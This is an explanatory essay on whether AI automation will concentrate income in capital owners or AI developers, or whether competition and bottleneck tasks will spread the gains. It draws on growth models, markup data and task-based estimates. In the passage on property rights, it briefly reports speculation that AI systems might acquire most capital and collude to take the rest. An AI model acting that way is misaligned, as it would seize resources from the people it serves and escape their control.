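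Differences in saving matter more when returns are high. If one family reinvests 80 percent of its capital income and another reinvests 40 percent, a 5 percent return makes the first family's fortune grow by 4 percent a year and the second's by 2, so the ratio between them doubles about every 36 years. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent after full automation. At 20 percent, the ratio would double about every 10 years. The family that saves less can also live on its wages today, but in a fully automated economy it would have little income besides the return on its capital.

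Large investors can also earn higher returns because some investment costs are fixed. An adviser who costs 100,000 dollars a year and raises returns by one percentage point is worth hiring only for someone with more than 10 million dollars to invest. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the best returns between 1980 and 2010, and he attributed this to their ability to hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments.

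Many of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now, according to Trammell and Patel. Economists mostly attribute the rise to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value. A large fund can send experts to examine a start-up's technology, so it often offers founders a better price than the public would. Anthropic, for example, was worth about 2 trillion dollars when the public could first buy its shares. Small investors could get some of the earlier growth by owning Amazon or Google shares, but the value of those shares also depends on the companies' other businesses.

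AI might reduce this advantage by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns is unlikely to disappear. They also point out that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to pay to list their shares for everyone else.

Inequality between countries could stop shrinking too. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they have many workers who become much more productive with modern equipment. If robots can do the work, a country gains nothing from having many workers, and its income depends mainly on how much capital it starts with. Natural resources could help some countries attract capital, as oil has attracted data centres to the Gulf states, but they earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in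 poor countries.

Within rich countries, new entrepreneurs regularly overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect this to end if the entrepreneurs are AI systems that existing investors own. An heir who spent the family fortune could not earn it back, and parents could use trusts to prevent heirs from spending it. Eventually, most wealth would belong to families that were rich when automation arrived, saved nearly everything and took the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel think a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this.

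### Owners can gain while people still work

Full automation may take a very long time or never happen. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) show in *Uneven Growth* how owners can gain from automation even when people still do most of the work.

Their argument depends on how people save. In the textbook growth model, savers will supply any amount of capital as long as it earns a fixed minimum return. Automation briefly pushes the return above that minimum, so people invest more until it comes back down, and in the long run workers get all the gains in productivity. Moll and colleagues assume instead that each household has a small chance every year of losing its whole fortune, through a failed investment, for example, or because a generation spends it all. Since people have to keep rebuilding fortunes from their wages, they need a higher return before they will hold more capital. The long-run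 return is:

return to wealth = ρ + p × σ × net capital share

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time (it is not the elasticity of substitution). The net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is 4 percent and σ is 2, a rise in the net capital share from 20 to 30 percent raises the return by 0.8 percentage points.

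That can be enough to stop wages from rising. When markets are competitive, the productivity gain from automation has to equal the rise in wages times labour's share of income, plus the rise in the rental price of capital times capital's share. Moll and colleagues assume that automation since 1980 raised productivity by about 2.5 percent. Capital's share before depreciation was 34.5 percent, and renting machinery cost 11.5 percent of its value a year. If that cost rises by a tenth, capital owners gain 3.45 percent of output. This is more than the productivity gain, so wages have to fall by a bit more than 1 percent.

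Moll and colleagues then asked what automation would have done to American incomes if it had caused the whole fall in the labour share between 1980 and 2014. They estimated each wage group's exposure to automation from its share of routine jobs. In the model, wages at the 25th percentile fall by 10 percent in the long run, and wages at the 95th percentile rise by 7 percent. Total incomes in the bottom half fall by 5 to 10 percent, and incomes in the top 0.1 percent rise by 55 percent, nearly all of it from capital.

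In Moll and colleagues' model, an index of inequality among the very rich rises from 0.54 to 0.65. The richest tenth of the top 1 percent go from receiving about 35 percent of that group's income to about 45 percent. The index's increase is 70 to 75 percent of the one in the actual data, but this is an upper estimate because they attribute the whole fall in the labour share to automation, while acknowledging that other forces contributed. They also report that the model doesn't match the speed at which top incomes rose.

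Moll and colleagues set markups to zero, so no firm in their model charges more than its costs. The model still produces stagnant wages and much larger fortunes. They say that a mix of automation and rising markups would have similar effects on inequality at the top, though monopoly could make the outcome worse.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the model is exactly 1, so accumulating capital doesn't change the income shares. The capital share rises because machines take over tasks that people used to do, which raises B in the formula above while the exponent stays at zero. AI agents could raise capital's share in the same way without the elasticity rising above 1.

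Trammell and Patel worry about fortunes that families never lose, but until full automation, long-lived fortunes could be better for wages than their essay suggests. In Moll and colleagues' model, if families lose their fortunes less often, savers supply capital more readily, the return on capital falls, and workers get more of the gains from automation. Below a certain loss rate, average wages rise. This effect depends on extra capital making workers more productive, so it would disappear under full automation.

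### How far the capital share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he notes that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are well below 1, and at those values accumulating capital raises labour's share. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (2020), Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, probably the largest collection for the United States. They report that economists still disagree about the value, and that the estimates differ mainly because the studies model technical change differently.

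Trammell and Patel don't dispute this, and they cite Knoblach and colleagues as evidence that Piketty was wrong about the past. All the estimates come from economies in which people had to operate, repair or supervise the machines, so they are weak evidence about machines that don't need people. They do make it harder to believe that the change has already happened.

Albrecht's other objection is about what stops accumulation. People will add to the stock of capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and to compensate them for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. For the capital share to reach 100 percent while workers still earn something, the return has to stay above that hurdle however much capital there is. An elasticity above 1 doesn't guarantee this. It does guarantee that the return stops falling at some floor, which is:

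floor = starting return × (starting capital share)^(1/(s − 1))

Suppose machines initially earn 12 percent a year before depreciation and lose 5 percent of their value each year. If savers want a 3 percent return after depreciation, they keep adding machines until the return before depreciation falls to 8 percent. Capital again starts with 40 percent of income. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 2, the return cannot fall below 4.8 percent, so it can reach 8 percent. Accumulation stops there, with capital per worker at about five times its starting level and capital's share of income at 60 percent. With an elasticity of 5, the return cannot fall below about 9.5 percent, so accumulation never stops and capital's share keeps rising towards 100 percent.

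Albrecht thinks AI could raise the hurdle as well as the elasticity. Advanced chips may lose around 30 percent of their value each year because newer chips are so much better, so owners would need a return of about 33 percent to keep buying them. But the same improvement means that next year's money buys more computing, so the stock of computing power can keep growing even when savers invest no more than before. Albrecht doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. Chips also haven't reliably lost value this fast lately. In a June 2026 interview, Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier.

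More machines also don't guarantee their owners a larger share of income. The number of transistors in the world has multiplied perhaps a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to a result by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cited. Trammell described Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people quickly run out of valuable uses for it. AI may have changed this by creating new uses, which would also explain the higher rent for the H100.

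In the same interview Trammell was more cautious than the essay had been. He said no product yet has a fully automated supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, only around half of the value goes to capital once he counts the labour that went into parts and machinery, and that share has been very stable. He called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share ambiguous, because people who quickly had all the machine-made goods they wanted might spend most of their money on the few services they still wanted from a human. But he expects people to keep spending most of their money on new machine-made goods, as they have for centuries.

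Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, largely dismisses Albrecht's calculations because Trammell and Patel assume that capital has already replaced labour, so the rate at which it does so no longer matters. That is a fair reading of their essay, but Albrecht is asking how an economy would get to that point and whether it might stop partway. I would put more weight on his question for the next few decades. Even stopping partway would be a very large change. If the capital share rose from 40 percent to 60 or 70, owners would receive an additional 20 to 30 percent of national income.

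### Whether the owners would keep it

Trammell and Patel assume that today's property rights would survive in a world where machines do everything. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it implausible that AI could become so capable and still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. If AI does produce abundance, he expects people's ideas about ownership to change considerably. He also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they wanted.

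That last argument holds only if people without capital would receive the goods. Robots could make food very cheap, but someone with no wage and no savings couldn't buy it at any price above zero. Mowshowitz makes this point against commentators who trust markets to solve the problem. He argues that people without capital in such a world would depend on redistribution or charity, but that a very small tax could make all of them rich by present standards.

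Mowshowitz agrees with Thompson about property rights. He lists several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will keep control of their investment decisions, and that governments will always respect property claims of any size. He thinks extreme inequality obviously follows if you grant all of these, but he doesn't grant them. If AI systems could own property, the ones that invested best would gradually acquire most of it, and he thinks they might eventually work together to take the rest.

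Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, even under existing law. He argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would identify the kinds worth buying much sooner than people would.

These objections are about who would own the capital after full automation. A claims handler who had lost their job would be no better off if AI systems owned the insurer instead of shareholders. But the objections do weaken the prediction that today's rich families will inherit nearly everything, since a government, or whoever controlled the most capable AI systems, could take the capital from those families.

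Some historians of democracy think that ordinary people won the vote because industry needed their work, and would lose their influence if it no longer did. Trammell and Patel partly answer this by arguing that people can also have power because they can cause destruction, and that AI may spread this ability more widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. Kulveit finds this unconvincing because states that ran mostly on machines would have less to fear from a virus, and would see a large population that could make one as a danger to reduce.

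## The case that competition will spread the gains

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks fears of an AI monopoly have so far proved wrong. His New York Times essay *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong* argues that AI companies have become fiercely competitive. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's summary of the essay, customers can switch easily, open models give them more choice, and rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has sharply cut costs. If this continues, AI developers will keep little of what businesses save by replacing workers with agents. Most of the savings will go to the businesses, which will pass them on to customers if they face competition too.

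In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), Furman compares AI with the internet companies of the 2000s. People whose friends used Facebook had to use it too, but one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT, and switching between them has been fairly easy so far. He thinks AI companies' valuations and spending make sense only if a winner takes most of the market, which he considers far from certain.

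He also doubts that most customers will need the best model. He suggests the leading developers may be building the equivalent of a car that goes 500 miles an hour, which would matter to racing drivers but not to people who are happy at 100. Like Smith, he makes an exception for cybersecurity. He thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge about AI from spreading, so a leader can keep a small advantage at most.

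The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, calls AI perhaps the most competitive technology market ever. In four weeks in late 2025, the model at the top of the leaderboard changed four times. He adds that no developer has shown it can turn a lead into faster progress, as the pessimists' feedback loop from one model to the next would require. But the lead can change every week among the same three or four companies, so this is better evidence against a monopoly than against dominance by a few firms.

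### How a cheaper rival limits the price

The most a developer can charge for an agent is the price of the next-best agent plus whatever the extra quality is worth to the buyer. Suppose the next-best agent for handling insurance claims runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its parameters are published. Many cloud providers offer the agent, so its price stays near the running cost of 3,000 dollars a year. Its mistakes cost the insurer another 5,000 a year. The leading developer's agent makes mistakes that cost only 1,000, so the developer can charge up to 4,000 dollars more, or 7,000 a year. Without the open-weight agent, it could charge nearly as much as a claims handler's 80,000 dollar salary.

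The limit on the leader's price falls when the cheaper model improves, even if no customer switches to it. If a new open-weight release made mistakes costing only 2,000 dollars, the leader could charge no more than 4,000 dollars for the same agent. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that this has happened in China, where developers have based their prices on those of the open-weight developer DeepSeek since early 2025, including for customers who never used DeepSeek.

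A buyer could also run an open-weight model on its own hardware. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* puts the cost of a server with eight older Nvidia chips at roughly 15,000 dollars a month, or 180,000 a year. If one such server could run 60 claims-handling agents, each would cost an insurer 3,000 dollars a year. An insurer that needed only ten would pay 18,000 dollars per agent, so a small firm would spend less by renting the same model from a cloud provider that keeps its servers busy.

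Open-weight models also make it harder for the leading developers to raise prices together. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that if they tried, many customers could move to less capable models, because switching takes only a change of settings. It adds that a business keeps both its data and the model it has fine-tuned on that data. This is right about the data, but the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters, so a business can take a fine-tuned model elsewhere only if the model is open-weight.

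Switching costs also raise the limit on the leader's price here. If they are 5,000 dollars a year, as assumed earlier, the leader could charge up to 12,000 instead of 7,000. The insurer would still save 68,000 dollars of the old salary, and what happens to that money depends on competition between insurers.

### Customers who still pay for the best model

Some customers will pay twenty times as much for a slightly better model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about 10 dollars on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. If a programmer costs 60 dollars an hour, the American model is worth the extra 9.50 dollars if it saves about nine and a half minutes of the programmer's time per hour. An agent that worked without a programmer would have to justify its higher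 price in another way, such as by finishing more tasks.

*State of AI* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people used it. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most heavily used models at nearly 2 dollars per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while a small model from the Chinese developer Qwen had few users at 5 cents. *State of AI* attributes this to weak sensitivity to price, and concludes that developers of closed models keep their pricing power for critical work. But the models compared differ greatly in quality, so the data don't show what customers would do if Claude's price rose and its quality stayed the same.

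*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, cites research that moving from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved customers $25 billion. Customers mostly stayed with closed models, either because those models were worth the extra money to them or because switching was harder than changing a setting.

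Developers can also sell at several prices at once. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a single developer's most expensive model can cost 200 times as much as its cheapest, about ten times more than the difference in running costs would explain. This lets a developer charge a bank's security team a high price without losing customers who only want their email summarised. The same study reports that closed developers cut their prices after each major open-weight release, and that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The lower figure is still above the American threshold for high concentration and is about what a market with five equal firms would have.

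Competition may also move profits instead of removing them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that open-weight models put more pressure on the model itself than on what developers sell around it, such as proprietary data, access to customers and software that coordinates agents. A developer that earned its money from these could charge little for its model and still do well. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes a similar point about persistent memory, an agent's record of earlier work, which a customer would lose by switching providers.

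### Who would pay for training

Developers would have no money to train the next model if competition pushed the price of agents down to running costs. If AI raised productivity but competition kept prices too low for developers to profit, Furman would expect a bear market and real problems in the credit system, though nothing like the global financial crisis. Customers would be better off, at least until developers ran short of money.

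Prices therefore have to stay somewhat above running costs, and the question is how many developers that margin can support. In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reject the idea that one firm could serve the whole market more cheaply than several. They argue that companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, where a model learns by practising tasks, rather than to collect the most training data. This weakens the pessimists' argument that a shortage of public text protects the incumbents, though building good environments also takes money and skilled people.

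Goldstein and Salib think some market power may be good, because the prospect of profit gives firms a reason to invest in innovation. They describe the AI industry as highly innovative though it has only a few firms, and warn that breaking up its market power could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. On this view, customers would gain mostly from models getting better and cheaper over time, while developers would keep a profit margin throughout.

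Copying a good model is much cheaper than building the best one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading training run costs 18 to 38 billion dollars by 2030. Adapting an open-weight model to match the previous generation costs about 5 million dollars, partly through distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. In this scenario, closed models become luxury products whose development is funded by a minority of customers, while open-weight models do the routine coding, drafting and agent work at prices closed models can't match.

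This is a projection, and it depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Without a new open-weight model to start from, nobody could produce a good-enough agent for 5 million dollars. Some companies have a reason to keep publishing such models, or to support those that do. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter in favour of open-weight AI, whose signatories include the chip maker AMD and Amazon, which rents out compute. The letter presents open-weight models as a way to strengthen competition and share the benefits of AI broadly. These models would also raise demand for chips and data centres, and when compute is scarce, part of the price of agents is economic rent for the owners of compute, even if that price is very low.

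So far there is little sign that AI developers have used market power to harm customers. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* notes that after several years of regulatory investigations, durable market power and demonstrable harm "remain elusive". But Korinek and Vipra would expect little evidence of either at this stage, since online platforms also lost money for years before the survivors raised their prices.

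### Large firms adopt first and smaller ones follow

Cheap agents benefit customers only if the firms that use them have to pass on the savings. If the insurer kept the 60,000 dollars it saved, the poorer half of American households would get only about 600 dollars of it as shareholders. If it cut premiums by the full 60,000, and those households paid 30 percent of all premiums, they would save 18,000 dollars.

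*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examines whether AI makes the firms that use it more or less competitive. In the paper's model, firms differ in productivity and each sells its own version of a product. More productive firms are larger, and their customers are less sensitive to price, so these firms charge higher markups. To adopt AI, a firm must pay a fixed cost, which represents reorganising its work, training staff and securing its data. It then replaces some of its other workers with AI and workers who have AI skills. Only firms above a certain level of productivity find adoption worthwhile.

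The insurance example shows how this can help large firms first and small ones later. Suppose adopting agents costs an insurer a fixed 1 million dollars a year, plus 20,000 dollars for each agent, and each agent replaces a claims handler who costs 80,000. An insurer must replace at least 17 handlers to save money. If the price of an agent falls to 3,000 dollars, an insurer that has already replaced 100 handlers saves another 1.7 million dollars a year, but the minimum falls only to 13 handlers, so few smaller insurers adopt agents. If the fixed cost also falls to 300,000 dollars, an insurer with four handlers can save money by adopting them.

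Firooz and colleagues distinguish between what firms that already use AI gain when it gets cheaper and what new adopters gain. While AI is expensive and rare, the gains go mostly to existing users, and large firms take market share from small ones. Later, the gains go mostly to new adopters. The largest tenth of firms' share of sales therefore rises until about 15 percent of firms have adopted AI, then falls. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18 percent of businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

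That prediction has a thin margin. Firooz and colleagues chose their model's settings to match data on American firms, and the model produces an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, right at the peak in concentration. The fixed cost of adoption is only about 4 percent below the value at which concentration is highest. Other surveys find far more adoption, including one in which about 70 percent of executives said their firms actively used AI. Those surveys cover different firms and use different questions, but their results show how much a 15 percent threshold depends on what counts as adoption.

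Firooz and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which a firm's data make its AI more productive. Even though large firms produce more data, concentration still rises and then falls. But they had to assume how much data matter, so this result doesn't settle the dispute with Sharp and colleagues, who expect data to keep strengthening the largest firms.

Falling concentration doesn't guarantee that customers get the savings. In Firooz and colleagues' model, when AI spreads because it has become cheaper to run, the average markup rises throughout, because firms that use AI keep some of what they save. The average markup eventually falls only when adoption itself gets cheaper, because small firms with low markups then gain customers. The best policy in the model is still a subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' revenue, since the extra output is worth more than the harm from higher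 markups.

### What has happened in American industries

Firooz and colleagues also looked for the pattern in data on American companies. Few datasets record which firms use AI, so they used job adverts as a proxy, reasoning that a firm asking for AI skills is probably investing in AI. The adverts came from Lightcast, which collects them from more than 40,000 websites. The share of adverts related to AI rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to over 2.5 percent in 2025.

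Firooz and colleagues then tested whether industries where these adverts grew faster also became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues had found this for 2010 to 2018, using the share of employees with AI skills. Firooz and colleagues found the same for those years, but the relationship disappeared between 2019 and 2025. The table shows the change in concentration associated with one standard deviation more growth in AI adverts, which is roughly the difference between a typical industry and one with unusually fast growth. Results in italics are not statistically significant.

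| | 2010–2018, industries with five or more firms | 2010–2018, all industries | 2019–2025, industries with five or more firms | 2019–2025, all industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +5.6 points | *+0.1 points* | *−1.8 points* |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | +30% | +23% | *+0.6%* | *−2.4%* |
| Average markup | +5.3% | *−0.2%* | +4.2% | +3.6% |

The later estimates for industries with five or more firms are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one, but they don't show that AI has reduced concentration. They are consistent with an economy near the top of the curve, where more AI makes little difference to concentration, or with one where the two are no longer closely related.

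Firooz and colleagues report that markups rose with AI use in both periods. The evidence is weaker for the earlier period, where the result is significant only at the 10 percent level and disappears when they include all industries. The result for 2019 to 2025 holds in both samples. They measure a markup as sales divided by the cost of goods sold, so some of the increase could come from bookkeeping. If a firm replaced production workers with software and recorded the software as overhead, its measured markup would rise even if its profit stayed the same. Still, the clearest recent result is that markups rose, which fits poorly with the optimists' case. Firooz and colleagues also cite research finding that large firms are more likely to use AI to set their prices, and that the firms that do so have grown faster and raised their markups.

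Job adverts miss a lot of what agents do, because a firm that subscribes to a ready-made agent may never advertise for anyone with AI skills. One of the search terms, "Transformers", is the name of the design behind most language models, but it could also pick up adverts for electrical engineers. The sales figures come from Compustat, which mostly covers listed companies, so they leave out many of the small firms whose growth would reduce concentration.

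Firooz and colleagues label their paper an incomplete draft, and their model covers AI developers in little detail. It has many AI producers, and new ones enter whenever there is profit to be made. Each charges 50 percent more than its costs, and more entry makes AI cheaper for users. So the paper examines competition between insurers, shops and manufacturers in a world where competition between developers already works. If a few developers could charge an access fee like the one in Athey and Scott Morton's model, the fee would act as a higher fixed cost of adoption. A rise of just over 4 percent in that cost would put the economy in Firooz and colleagues' model back on the side of the peak where the largest firms gain from each new adopter.

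### Starting a firm with fewer people

Agents could also reduce the size a firm needs to compete. Suppose a new insurer needs a claims handler, a bookkeeper and a compliance officer for a third of a working week each. If it has to hire three full-time people at 80,000 dollars each, it pays 240,000 for work that a large insurer, which can keep all its staff busy, gets for 80,000. If agents cost 20,000 dollars for a full year's work, both insurers pay 20,000. The new insurer then no longer pays more because it is small, though it could already have hired part-time staff or outsourced the work, and it still needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it.

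Small businesses expect AI to help them in this way, according to a Salesforce survey that Firooz and colleagues cite, but there isn't much evidence yet that it does. The most relevant study they mention, by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, compares two kinds of progress. Cheaper computing, such as the arrival of Amazon's cloud service, favoured large firms with plenty of data and increased concentration. Better ways of processing raw data, including large language models, helped smaller firms that used less AI and reduced concentration. Small firms may have benefited because language models can read contracts, emails and invoices without a specialised team preparing the documents first. But the study covers language models in general, not agents that run parts of a business.

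Start-ups that sell AI tools may gain the most from open-weight models. A language model needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools and tells it how to go about a task. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that the owner of a closed model will build only a limited number of harnesses, while anyone can build and sell one for an open-weight model. That could produce agents for trades too small to interest a frontier developer. Another Brookings article, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, warns that start-ups building on closed models face the conflict of interest that Besanson modelled, and that their supplier can cut them off at will. A start-up that runs an open-weight model itself avoids these problems, although it may have to use a less capable model.

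### Less experienced workers catch up

AI can also narrow the gaps between workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant, according to Social Europe. The assistant, trained on millions of earlier conversations, suggested questions and explanations. Productivity rose 15 percent overall and about 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled workers. Workers two months into the job with the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

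Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found a similar effect across levels of education. They gave 1,174 adults an online business problem and let a random group use AI. People with more education outscored people with less by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, about a quarter as much.

Participants' skills didn't change as much, and the gap came back when they did a follow-up task without AI. Cruces and colleagues also found that heavy users of the assistant did well on the main task regardless of effort, but did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. A firm that staffs its claims department with novices and an AI assistant is therefore relying on the assistant, and the assistant's supplier may be able to charge for that.

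These results support the case for competition in two ways. Small firms often can't attract the most experienced people, so a tool that makes novices nearly as good would reduce one advantage of large employers. Pay could also become more equal among workers if employers compete for novices. But if many people can do the job, an insurer may hire novices at novice wages and stop paying for experience.

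Both studies tested an assistant that helped a person do the work. An agent that can do the work alone gives novices no advantage over experts if the insurer no longer needs either of them.

Pay gaps between workers can therefore shrink while a larger share of income goes to owners. Social Europe says this may happen because part of production moves from labour to capital whenever AI takes over a task. It is also more worried than Furman about AI developers. If every bank, law firm and shop depended on a few AI systems, the owners of those systems could collect something like a toll from much of the economy.

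Even if competition keeps the gains from concentrating in a few firms, the customers who benefit are often not the workers who are displaced. A call centre in Manila serves customers in richer countries, and AI agents can increasingly handle the same calls. As the agents get cheaper, those customers save more and the people in Manila can charge less for their work.

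## The case that human work will stay necessary and paid

Almost everything a business produces takes several kinds of work, and if one kind becomes nearly free, the business still has to pay for the others. An insurer's AI agents may read every document about a flooded house within a minute, but somebody still has to go and look at the house. Economists call the visit a bottleneck task because nobody can yet automate it and it limits how much the other work can produce. If enough bottleneck tasks remain, much of the income that office workers lose to AI agents could go to the people who do those tasks rather than to AI developers or owners of capital.

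### Two tasks, one of them nearly free

Economists analyse this with a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks. People can do every task, machines can do some, and a firm gives each task to whichever costs less. Machines and people are perfect substitutes in tasks that both can do. Tasks are much poorer substitutes for one another, because doing more paperwork, for example, can't replace a home visit. Economists who expect bottlenecks to matter set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1.

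Suppose an economy has only two tasks, office work and care. Both cost 1 dollar a unit, and workers earn a total of 500 dollars a day from each. Then agents learn to do office work for 1 cent a unit, and all the office workers move into care at their old wage. Care workers now provide 1,000 units a day and earn 1,000 dollars. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, customers buy ten times as much office work as care when its price is 100 times lower. Agents therefore do 10,000 units of office work a day, 20 times what people used to do, for 100 dollars.

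Total spending is now 1,100 dollars, of which workers receive 1,000. Office work's share of spending has fallen from half to 9 percent, although far more of it gets done. A mix of office work and care that used to cost 1 dollar now costs about 30 cents, so the same wage buys 3.3 times as much. With an elasticity of 2, customers would have spent 99 percent of their money on agents.

The workers gain this much only if agents sell for what they cost to run. A developer with no rivals could charge 99 cents a unit, just under the human price. It would collect about 1,000 dollars, roughly half of all income, and wages would buy barely more than before. So bottlenecks can keep people employed without protecting them from a dominant supplier. The office workers must also be able to do the care work. If they can't, the existing care workers get most of the gains.

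### Acemoglu's estimate and its inputs

The best-known estimate of AI's effect from a task-based model is small. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each to estimate the rise in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of Acemoglu's paper, he started from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that 23 percent of those would be worth automating, which comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. His upper limit for the rise in productivity was 0.66 percent over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 14 percent on the affected tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate for the rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. If he was right,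 there isn't much income to concentrate, because even with no competition, AI developers couldn't collect more than a few percent of national income from tasks that make up 4.6 percent of it.

The inputs are based on earlier technology. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of what language models could help with, before agents could carry out long procedures by themselves. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision and depends on the cost of running AI, which has fallen a great deal. The 14 percent average saving is also far below the insurer's 75 percent saving on its claims handler. If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating, and the average saving were 30 percent, the same multiplication would give 7.5 percent.

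Other economists have used the same method with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes both inputs from more recent studies and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Aghion and Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1.

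*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more to the method, mainly because Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that could matter most. His formula adds up savings on work people already do, so it can't capture an AI system that invents a new drug or speeds up research.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects slow growth for some time even if AI becomes able to do much more. He argues that the output of a chain of tasks depends mostly on its weakest links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

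Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, with the output of all other tasks unchanged:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that went to the automated tasks before automation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only 2 percent larger. Jones and Tonetti also consider free, unlimited machine labour for all human cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by about 18 percent. It rises by 50 percent with σ at 0.5 and more than triples with σ at 0.75.

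In this calculation, the cognitive workers' income goes to manual workers and the owners of existing capital. AI developers get none of it, because something free and unlimited earns nothing. Manual workers and capital owners used to receive two thirds of the economy's income. They now receive all the income of an economy that is 18 percent larger, so their income rises by more than three quarters. The cognitive workers earn nothing, because the calculation assumes they can't move into other work. If they could, output would rise by more than 18 percent, and manual wages would rise by less than they do here.

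Past automation offers some support for the idea that people keep their share of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. People had fewer tasks left, but customers spent more on those tasks as the automated ones got cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement behind this "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate which ones machines did in each period. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had. When they assumed automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

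### What happens if some tasks are never automated

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future three times, changing only the share of tasks that people always keep.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, permanently | Falls to zero | Slows to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year |
| A share that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Stays near 37 percent | Keeps accelerating for a very long time |
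| None after some date | Rises to 100 percent | Explodes |

Workers eventually receive all the income if the 3 percent bottleneck is permanent, and capital eventually receives all of it if the bottleneck is removed. The last row of the table shows Trammell and Patel's forecast. They and Jones largely agree about how an economy with a last human task would work, but disagree about how soon, if ever, machines will do that task.

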